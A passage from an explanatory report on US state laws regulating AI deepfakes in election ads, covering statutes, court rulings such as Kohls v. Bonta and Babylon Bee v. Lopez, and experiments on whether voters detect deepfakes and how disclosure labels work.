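Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists state bills on deepfakes in elections. As of its October 21, 2026 update, 33 states had enacted at least one. Massachusetts's law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's, which leaves 31 states with such a law.

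Other totals differ, partly because people disagree about whether to count blocked laws. In August the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 29 states with laws in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), and listed California and Hawaii separately because courts had permanently blocked theirs. But California also has a labeling law, AB 2355, that those lawsuits did not challenge. It requires political committees to label ads that AI generated or substantially altered, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states that have passed a law, whether or not it was blocked. Totals also go out of date quickly. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* called Maryland the 30th state, and Louisiana enacted a law the next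 month.

Much larger totals usually include laws unrelated to elections. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. Some lists also include laws that let people sue over any unauthorized use of their face or voice. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* mentions Virginia for this reason, although the state's two election deepfake bills of 2025 were vetoed.

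### Bans and label requirements

Nearly all of the election laws require a label. Axios identified only three bans, in Texas, Minnesota and Maryland. MultiState also lists Oregon as a ban, but Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) describes Oregon's law as a disclosure rule. A November 2024 count by the R Street Institute, a think tank, supports Axios' description. Oregon had already passed its law by then, and R Street found that 18 of the 20 states with such laws required disclosure and only Texas and Minnesota had bans.

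Some states prescribe the label's exact words and letter size, while others require only a clear notice. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and the date and time it made the deepfake. In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue to have it taken down, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison. In Minnesota, a state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or the office.

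MultiState found that most laws with a time limit apply for 90 days before an election, a period that would have covered both September ads. Some states, unlike Texas, also specify how early voting affects the time limit. Minnesota's ban covers the period after absentee voting starts, and Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) applies from 60 days before voting starts. Under Montana's wording, Goodwin would not have had to argue about when an election begins. Maryland's ban applies all year. California's, which a judge struck down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), ran from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it.

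Most of the laws cover only media realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the event shown took place, which excludes obvious jokes. Many also explicitly exempt satire.

### Complaints in Colorado, New York and Montana

In August, Colorado's secretary of state began investigating a 45-second video by the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute opposed Proposition NN, a ballot measure to let the state spend some tax revenue on schools that it would otherwise have to refund. State Senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, had sponsored the bill that put the measure on the ballot. The video shows an AI-generated Kipp as a grocery clerk who refuses to hand over a customer's change because management has decided to keep it for education.

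Kipp was running for re-election. She filed her complaint on August 5, exactly 90 days before the election, and a spokesman for the secretary of state called it the first filed within the law's time limits, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*. The video showed a small notice for about three seconds that read, "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" The law requires a different statement, that the edited video "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful," in letters about as large as the ad's other text.

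Kipp had a strong case on the label alone because an official could compare the words on the screen with those in the statute, whereas Goodwin's complaint in Texas depended on what Patrick's campaign had intended. But Colorado's law exempts satire, and a senator working a supermarket checkout is a joke much like Patrick's scenes at the football games. The office decided on August 19 to investigate and had until September 18 to finish. The video was still online on August 24.

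The New York complaint raised the same issue. Axios reported that Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from a Republican's campaign for governor because, they said, it lacked the label the state requires on "materially deceptive" media. The Republican answered that the ad was satire. Both reports came before any decision, so they don't show how far a claim of satire protected either video.

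Montana's commissioner of political practices did decide that question. In August, he concluded that a political committee's mailers with AI-generated pictures of state legislators were satire, and said he would dismiss three candidates' complaints about them. Some of the mailers, sent by Accountability in State Government, showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins to represent bills they had supported. One showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), an announcement by the committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, reports the decision.

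The gas pump is an obvious joke. The pride flags are harder to judge, because politicians often pose with flags and a voter could easily mistake such a picture for a real photograph. Like the lines in Paxton's ad, the pictures exaggerated positions that their targets had taken.

### Why the First Amendment protects some deepfakes

A law on election deepfakes restricts speech because of its content. To apply it, an official has to decide whether an ad shows a candidate, whether the scene really happened and, in some states, whether the ad could hurt that candidate. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that content-based laws face strict scrutiny even if lawmakers had good motives. Part of the Texas Election Code failed that test in *Stafford*. Courts are especially wary when the speech is political, since officials could use a vague law against their critics.

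A deepfake does not lose this protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and the lead opinion refused to treat all false speech as unprotected. States can punish some kinds of falsehood, such as defamation and fraud, but those usually involve a specific harm. Someone who sues for fraud, for example, has to show that they relied on the lie and were harmed by it. Most deepfake laws require no proof that a voter was fooled or a candidate lost support.

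Parody has firmer protection because it is not meant to be believed. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court threw out a damages award to the preacher Jerry Falwell over a crude mock advertisement that no reasonable reader would have taken as fact. This reasoning is harder to apply to deepfakes, because a parody has to resemble the real thing, and the closer the resemblance, the more viewers will think it is real.

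### The rulings in California and Hawaii

The leading case began with a video that Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan," posted in July 2024. In it, an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls labeled the video as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers. Kohls sued the same day.

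One of the laws, AB 2839, banned deceptive media about candidates and let anyone who received it sue for damages. Candidates could post labeled deepfakes of themselves, and satirists could post labeled satire. Judge John Mendez struck the law down in August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, but he found several faults in how the state had gone about it:

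- The law punished deepfakes that could hurt a candidate and ignored flattering ones, which is discrimination by viewpoint. Under such a rule, Crockett's image of herself before a large crowd would have been legal however many people it misled.
- It applied to media that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm.
- Because any recipient could sue, Mendez wrote, almost anyone could act as "a censorship czar."
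- California had not shown that narrower measures would fail. It could have limited lawsuits to candidates who were actually harmed, or limited the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote.

Mendez also rejected the labeling requirement for satire, because a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." Missing satire exemptions were only one of the problems with the California and Hawaii laws, though *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the rulings to them. A better exemption would not have fixed AB 2839's viewpoint discrimination or made it harder to sue under the law.

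The other law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block deceptive posts about candidates. Mendez ruled that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, overrides AB 2655. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides had filed their briefs by March 2026. The briefs dealt with AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 appears to stand.

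Hawaii's law, Act 191, made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. A disclaimer made the media legal, but a video's disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The law also required creators who altered existing material to cite the original. The satirical website The Babylon Bee sued, along with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels."

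In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for the plaintiffs. The state had argued that the law did not apply to an openly satirical site because nobody could reasonably believe it. Park disagreed because readers had mistaken The Babylon Bee's jokes for news and fact-checkers had examined them. She also observed that candidates are unlikely to sue over deepfakes that help them, so in practice the law would mostly punish criticism.

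Hawaii's government defended the law with an argument close to Blakemore's parody defense of the football ad, and Park rejected that argument. The satirists won partly by showing that people mistake satire for fact, which is also a good argument for labeling it.

Hawaii did not appeal and agreed to pay more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to *The Babylon Bee victorious in lawsuit challenging anti-free-speech law in Hawaii*, a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom. In July, Hawaii passed a different law that prohibits ads from using deepfakes of people without their consent.

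### The cases in Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's ban has survived so far, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. The law applies to anyone who shares a deepfake without the consent of the person shown and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence an election. The deepfake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted his Harris video without the parody label.

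The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused in February 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. The judges decided that the law did not threaten Kohls, because a video labeled as parody does not meet the law's definition of a deepfake. Franson's repost might meet it, since someone who saw the video without the label could believe Harris had said those things. But Franson, who had voted for the law, waited 16 months to sue, and the court denied her request because of the delay.

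Under this reading, Minnesota's ban is less strict than it looks. If the ban doesn't cover videos labeled as parody, satirists can protect themselves by adding a label, much as they could in a state with a labeling rule. But a video that is legal on its maker's account might be criminal when someone reposts it without the label.

The Eighth Circuit later declined to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* reports that the lower court is holding the case for possible coordination with a similar suit by Elon Musk's X Corp. A judge has dismissed X's claim under Section 230 but not its First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Minnesota's attorney general has asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks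 Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

Montana's case is more worrying for states that require labels. On September 16, eleven days after Patrick posted the football ad, a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its disclosure law against the committee behind the mailers and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel. The commissioner's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the lawsuit. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that the judge found a compelling interest in protecting elections, but also found that the law was too broad and discriminated by viewpoint. The law required disclaimers on negative ads, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) noted, so it had the same defect as California's.

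The Montana order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs, so the state could still enforce the law against everyone else. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) likewise describes the ruling as protecting Bartel and his committee during this election.

### The case for regulation and the case against it

The best argument for these laws is the one Texas made in *Stafford*, that rebuttals may come too late. Mendez pointed to defamation suits as an alternative, but they take even longer. California's expert witness told him that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Mendez gave more weight to evidence that tools such as X's Community Notes can correct false posts on a large scale. The Texas ads give some reason to doubt this, because neither Paxton's nor Patrick's is known to have carried a note.

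Supporters can add that a label leaves the message intact. Like Phelan, R Street compared AI labels with sponsor notices, a kind of notice the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). A judge might reject the comparison because a sponsor notice identifies the speaker, while an AI label comments on the speaker's content. Mendez and Park both applied strict scrutiny to the labels. Park relied on a Ninth Circuit decision that requires strict scrutiny even for a pure transparency rule if it compels noncommercial speech.

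Opponents have a strong argument that politicians would use these laws against their critics. Newsom, a prominent Democrat, condemned a joke video about his party's presidential candidate and signed a law against such videos. In Montana, the complaints about the mailers came from the candidates whose records they attacked. One complaint dated from April, so the committee faced possible penalties for about four months before the commissioner decided that its pictures were satire. The committee had lawyers from an advocacy group. Without that help, a volunteer who made a similar flyer might have stopped distributing it, and other critics might never have made one.

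This argument is much stronger against bans and laws that let any viewer sue than against requiring a short label on paid ads from professionally staffed campaigns such as Paxton's or Patrick's.

### Which rule would suit the Texas ads

The rule most likely to survive in court is a ban on false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, which Mendez suggested a state might adopt. Officials can check such statements easily, and a voter who believes one may lose the chance to vote. Neither Texas ad would have broken this rule, because neither was about how to vote.

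Of the rules that could cover the two ads, a narrow label requirement probably has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. It would apply to ads by candidates and political committees that realistically show a person saying or doing something that never happened, whether the scene flatters or attacks that person. It would exempt obvious parody. The label would be short and readable, without the giant letters Hawaii required, and the penalty would be a civil fine. Only an election agency or the person shown could enforce the requirement. Phelan's failed Texas bill was fairly similar, but it carried possible jail time and had no exemption for satire.

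Such a rule could plausibly cover "King James," if federal law allowed a state to apply it to a Senate candidate. Paxton would have called the ad parody, a description that fits the invented verses better than the conversational closing lines. The joke about the Bible would still have worked with a notice that Talarico never gave this reading.

Patrick's football ad would probably qualify as parody and need no label. Lawmakers could cover it by dropping the parody exemption, but the rule would then be much easier to challenge, because a satirist could raise the objection that succeeded in California. A ban would be even easier to challenge. Minnesota's definition of a deepfake might cover Paxton's ad, but probably not a scene about a happiness tax.

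None of these rulings binds a Texas court. California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents on compelled disclosure helped the challengers, while Texas is in the Fifth. A Texas judge could therefore be more willing to uphold a labeling requirement, though after *Stafford* lawmakers would be unwise to rely on that.

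## What such ads do to voters

A labeling rule is based on two assumptions: that voters may mistake a deepfake for real footage, and that a notice will limit the harm. Experiments support the first assumption more than the second. Most of the experiments used invented people or politicians from earlier elections. No poll or ad test of "King James" or the football ad appears to be public, so any estimate of their effects has to start from studies of other videos.

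### Whether viewers can spot current AI video

Viewers now recognize a realistic AI-generated speaker as fake only about half the time. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. They showed a sample of these, mixed with real clips, to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. Each clip was silent and lasted five seconds. The volunteers identified 52.6 percent of the generated clips as fake and 76 percent of the real clips as real. In two other deepfake collections, they identified 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes.

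The volunteers identified as fake 76.5 percent of the clips generated by Grok Imagine, but only 25.2 percent of those that the open-weight model LTX 2.3 made from a still picture. They also called 24 percent of the real clips fake, so they could hardly tell the LTX clips from real footage. This matters for campaign ads because a campaign has plenty of pictures of its opponent to start from.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found the opposite about clips made from pictures. Its 87 viewers recognized 79 percent of those as AI-generated, but only 43 percent of clips made from a written description, and they judged 60 percent of all clips correctly. The study showed landscapes, historical scenes and film scenes instead of speakers and used an older LTX model, so the newer study is a better guide to the Texas ads.

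In a Utah Valley University study, almost 60 percent of participants thought a deepfake was real, and participants judged real videos authentic only half the time, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

Texans had some advantages over these viewers, because the September ads had sound and ran longer than five seconds, and many voters already knew how Talarico talked. But someone scrolling through X hasn't been warned that some clips are fake, as people in an experiment have, and may not study each one for faults.

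The detection figures matter more for the conversational last lines of "King James" than for the football ad, whose jokes showed that it was invented.

### Deepfakes compared with text and ordinary attack ads

Deepfakes can convince many people, but Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people believed them about as often as they believed false claims in text or audio. The researchers ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans in the fall of 2020, according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*. In one, participants scrolled through a news feed that mixed real and fake stories about Democratic presidential candidates.

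Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the deepfakes convinced more than 40 percent of participants that an invented scandal had happened. They also made people think less of the politician shown, about as much as negative campaign ads did. This is the closest available comparison to the choice Paxton's campaign faced, although the videos came from 2020 and current generators are much better.

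Video had more of an advantage over text in two newer experiments. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice on 2,085 people. The videos did substantial damage to the politicians' reputations, while the text versions did not.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) compared political deepfakes, which a first-year undergraduate quickly made with online tools, with text and synthetic audio in a sample of 443 people. In one comparison, 6 percent of people who read a false story later remembered the event as real, compared with 14 percent of those who saw a deepfake and 25 percent of those who saw one from a paid service, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. But the groups were small, and deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text across the study.

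Video probably does more harm than text in some cases, but there is little evidence that a deepfake does more harm than an ordinary attack ad. Reuters reported in March, after the Republican committee's ad, that strategists and experts thought such ads were effective (The Express Tribune, 2026). It also cited a 2025 study showing that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that the videos affect their opinions. Neither the opinions nor the study shows that a deepfake helps a campaign more than a conventional ad does, and strategists make money from selling ads.

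The Utah Valley University study found deepfakes about as persuasive as real video, according to KSL's headline. If that holds for attack ads, Paxton gained little by having a synthetic Talarico say the lines that were already on tape.

### Dislike that lasts after viewers stop believing

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who studies knowledge and belief, told Axios that an ad can affect people emotionally even when they recognize it as synthetic. She said someone who sees a public figure do something bad "might still have negative emotions about them as a result."

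Hameleers, Van der Meer and colleagues provide the best evidence for her view in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some participants watched a real political speech and others watched a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

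In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of Pelosi and Buma afterward. The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician, since the others already thought poorly of the politician. Among Americans, watching the video twice made the damage worse. The deepfakes did not change participants' political views or make Americans more sympathetic to the riot.

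Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. This seriously limits how well O'Connor's argument applies to Texas, because both September ads came out about eight weeks before election day. But the participants saw the deepfake only once or twice, while Texans heard the same attacks on Talarico in many ads over several months. Each new ad may have renewed a feeling that would otherwise have faded.

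Zelly Martin, a communication professor at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero in June that much of the damage from deepfakes would be done before the 30-day window in Texas law opened. But if the effect of a single deepfake fades after about a week, a ban matters most in the last month before the election. Martin's criticism applies more strongly to a campaign that repeats the same false picture of a candidate all year.

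In these videos, Pelosi and Buma said things that contradicted what they stood for, which probably made viewers suspicious. "King James" instead exaggerated a reputation Talarico already had. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) analyzed what 601 people wrote after watching political deepfakes of varying plausibility. People who distrusted the plausible one mostly blamed the politician's insincerity. Viewers of "King James" could similarly have sensed the falseness of Paxton's video but attributed it to Talarico, deciding he was a phony preacher.

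### What a disclosure label does

A clear warning reduces a deepfake's influence but leaves much of it in place. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In two of them, the deepfake showed a fictional local official confessing to taking a bribe. In the third, it showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake.

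The table gives the share of participants who believed the confession because of the video. It covers the two larger experiments, which also tested real footage of an actor reading the same script.

| Confession | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, with warning | Real video, no warning | Real video, wrongly labeled a deepfake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official who took a bribe | 86.5% | 47.1% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
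| Vegan who ate meat | 87.5% | 56.0% | 83.3% | 78.9% |

Each percentage comes from only 34 to 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the bribery results clearly differ from those of a comparison group that watched a version with the confession drowned out by noise. In that group, 10.4 percent thought the official guilty because of the video. On a seven-point scale of guilt, people who saw the deepfake with a warning rated him 0.6 standard deviations higher than the comparison group did. In the experiment with 175 people, the gap was 0.96 standard deviations.

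Some participants might have doubted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 people in the smallest experiment who had read it and said the video was a deepfake. More than half of them still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. A more serious problem is that the official was fictional. Participants knew almost nothing else about him, and some may have treated the confession as part of a story they had to judge. Voters, by contrast, could check what they saw of Talarico against plenty of other information.

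*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with much larger samples. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a fictional politician of being the driver. A deepfake warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. After setting aside the effects of their other changes to the video, the researchers attributed about 13 percent of the variation in guilt ratings to the warning in one experiment and 6 percent in the other.

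In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. This information and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

Labels on real ads are probably weaker than these warnings. Spearing and colleagues warned people that the content was "likely to be false" and kept the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds. The Republican committee's notice in March was faint and read only "AI GENERATED."

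Disclosing that AI made something may do little by itself. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted their views by almost 10 points, and labeling the text as AI-generated made no difference, although most participants believed the label. This is reasonable, since the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

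"King James" falls between a policy argument and a false confession. With a prominent label, viewers would have learned that Talarico never gave the reading, but he had in fact called God nonbinary, so the label would probably have corrected their beliefs about the event more than their opinion of him. A notice that Goodwin never said the lines attributed to her would have corrected more, because those lines had no known source.

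Fact-checks have produced conflicting results. Dan found that they reduced the harm to a politician's reputation. In a 2021 experiment, Hameleers and colleagues found that they made people less likely to believe the deepfake but did not repair the politician's reputation. FactCheck.org had a harder task in its article on "King James" than the fact-checks in either study did, because several of the remarks were real.

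### Whether voters punish the sponsor

Sarah Kreps of Cornell warned that Paxton's ad could turn the public's distrust of AI against him. She told Axios that voters "want authenticity, not AI-generated slop."

Surveys support her description of the public mood. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cited a May 2026 Siena University and New York Times poll as evidence that Americans are deeply skeptical of AI, and argued that AI ads might backfire. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reported three studies that asked more than 7,600 Americans about different ways campaigns use AI. Respondents disliked most of these uses and objected most strongly to deception.

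Experiments with labeled ads suggest that this dislike can hurt a sponsor. In 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed people ads for what he called "pretend candidates" in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Some of the study's roughly 1,000 participants saw a label based on state disclosure laws. Those participants rated the candidate the ad promoted as less trustworthy and less appealing, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. When the labeled ad was an attack, viewers tended to think worse of the attacker and not of the target.

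The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested labels on an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate. It made one version without AI and another with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions for the candidate, then showed each with and without a label. This design can separate reactions to the label from reactions to the footage. The label said that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, which could describe anything from a deepfake to a retouched background. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* presented the result as a warning about labels. Consultants have an interest in that conclusion, but it agrees with Brennen's.

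Voters knew much more about Paxton than these participants knew about an invented candidate. He had been attorney general for eleven years and had been impeached, so his reputation probably did not depend much on one ad. In Jungherr and colleagues' experiments, which used real parties, people condemned deceptive uses of AI, but their opinion of the party responsible did not fall by much. Kreps is probably right that the ad annoyed people, but less clearly right that it lost Paxton votes.

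Campaigns seem to have reached the same conclusion. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that fear of voters' reactions held campaigns back in 2024 but was "crumbling" by late 2025, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

The labeling experiments also help explain why so few campaigns disclose voluntarily. If viewers punish a sponsor for the label, a campaign that discloses its use of AI does worse than one that hides it. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage, at least among campaigns that use AI. It might also discourage some deepfakes, even if the label did little to protect the person shown.

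### Trust in real footage

Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, worries more that people will reject real video than that they will believe fakes. He told Axios that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 2025, when President Trump called a video from the White House AI-generated after his staff confirmed it was real.

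There is good evidence that false accusations of fakery can work. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) concluded from an experiment that discrediting genuine footage may be a successful strategy for politicians. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, wrongly labeling the real confession a deepfake cut the share who believed it by 24 percentage points. But the same label made little difference to belief in the vegan influencer's confession.

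A politician who dismisses a real video as a deepfake will probably persuade their own supporters most easily. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that people often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. These viewers had a reason to want the video to be fake, and the existence of deepfakes gave them an excuse to think it was.

It is less clear that seeing deepfakes makes people distrust video in general. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers called 36 percent of the real clips and about 57 percent of the generated ones AI-generated, which comes to less than half of all clips. They were therefore slightly more likely to call a clip real, although Sarfraz and colleagues concluded that they tended to assume clips were synthetic. The volunteers in *DF26* were even more inclined to believe what they saw. Testing Persily's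 concern would require measuring trust before and after people spent months watching AI ads, which neither study did.

General warnings about deepfakes may do more damage than the fakes. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people only that deepfakes exist, they were no more likely to call the real bribery video fake, but they were less sure that the official was guilty. Their average rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. Better training seems to avoid this problem. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,200 people in which training improved their ability to spot fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. The experiment used still images, and video may be harder to teach.

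Kreps also suggested that constant vigilance may be "tiring" and lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Persily thought that people who see a lot of artificial media may care less about what is true. Both ideas are plausible, but short experiments cannot test them well.

Talarico was best placed to benefit from any liar's dividend from "King James". A voter who learned that the ad was a deepfake might have assumed that he never said he hated Christianity, although a recording of the remark existed and his campaign did not deny it.

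### Why the November results cannot isolate either ad

Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen told Tuquero in June that the actual impact of AI ads "remains to be seen." The election did not settle the question. Measuring an ad's effect requires comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not, and vote totals combine both groups.

Finding out who had watched the ads wouldn't help much either. People who follow Patrick on X were likely to vote for him anyway, so a survey might find that viewers of the football ad favored him even if the ad had persuaded nobody. Many voters also saw other AI ads about Talarico and many ordinary ads. A change in the polls in September could have come from any of these ads or from national events.

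A rough calculation shows that a single ad's effect would be hard to see. Even if each of the roughly 907,000 views of Patrick's post by September 11 had come from a different Texas voter, those viewers would have been about 9 percent of the people who voted for lieutenant governor. A 10-point shift in the margin among them would have changed the statewide margin by less than one point. News coverage and reposts brought the ad to more people, but nobody knows how many.

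A campaign could have measured the ad's effect by showing it to one randomly chosen group of voters and an unrelated video to another, then asking both groups how they planned to vote. In an evenly divided electorate, a simple test of this kind would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point change in a candidate's support. The public polls of the Texas races in August and September interviewed at most a few thousand people each, and they did not randomly assign anyone to watch an ad.
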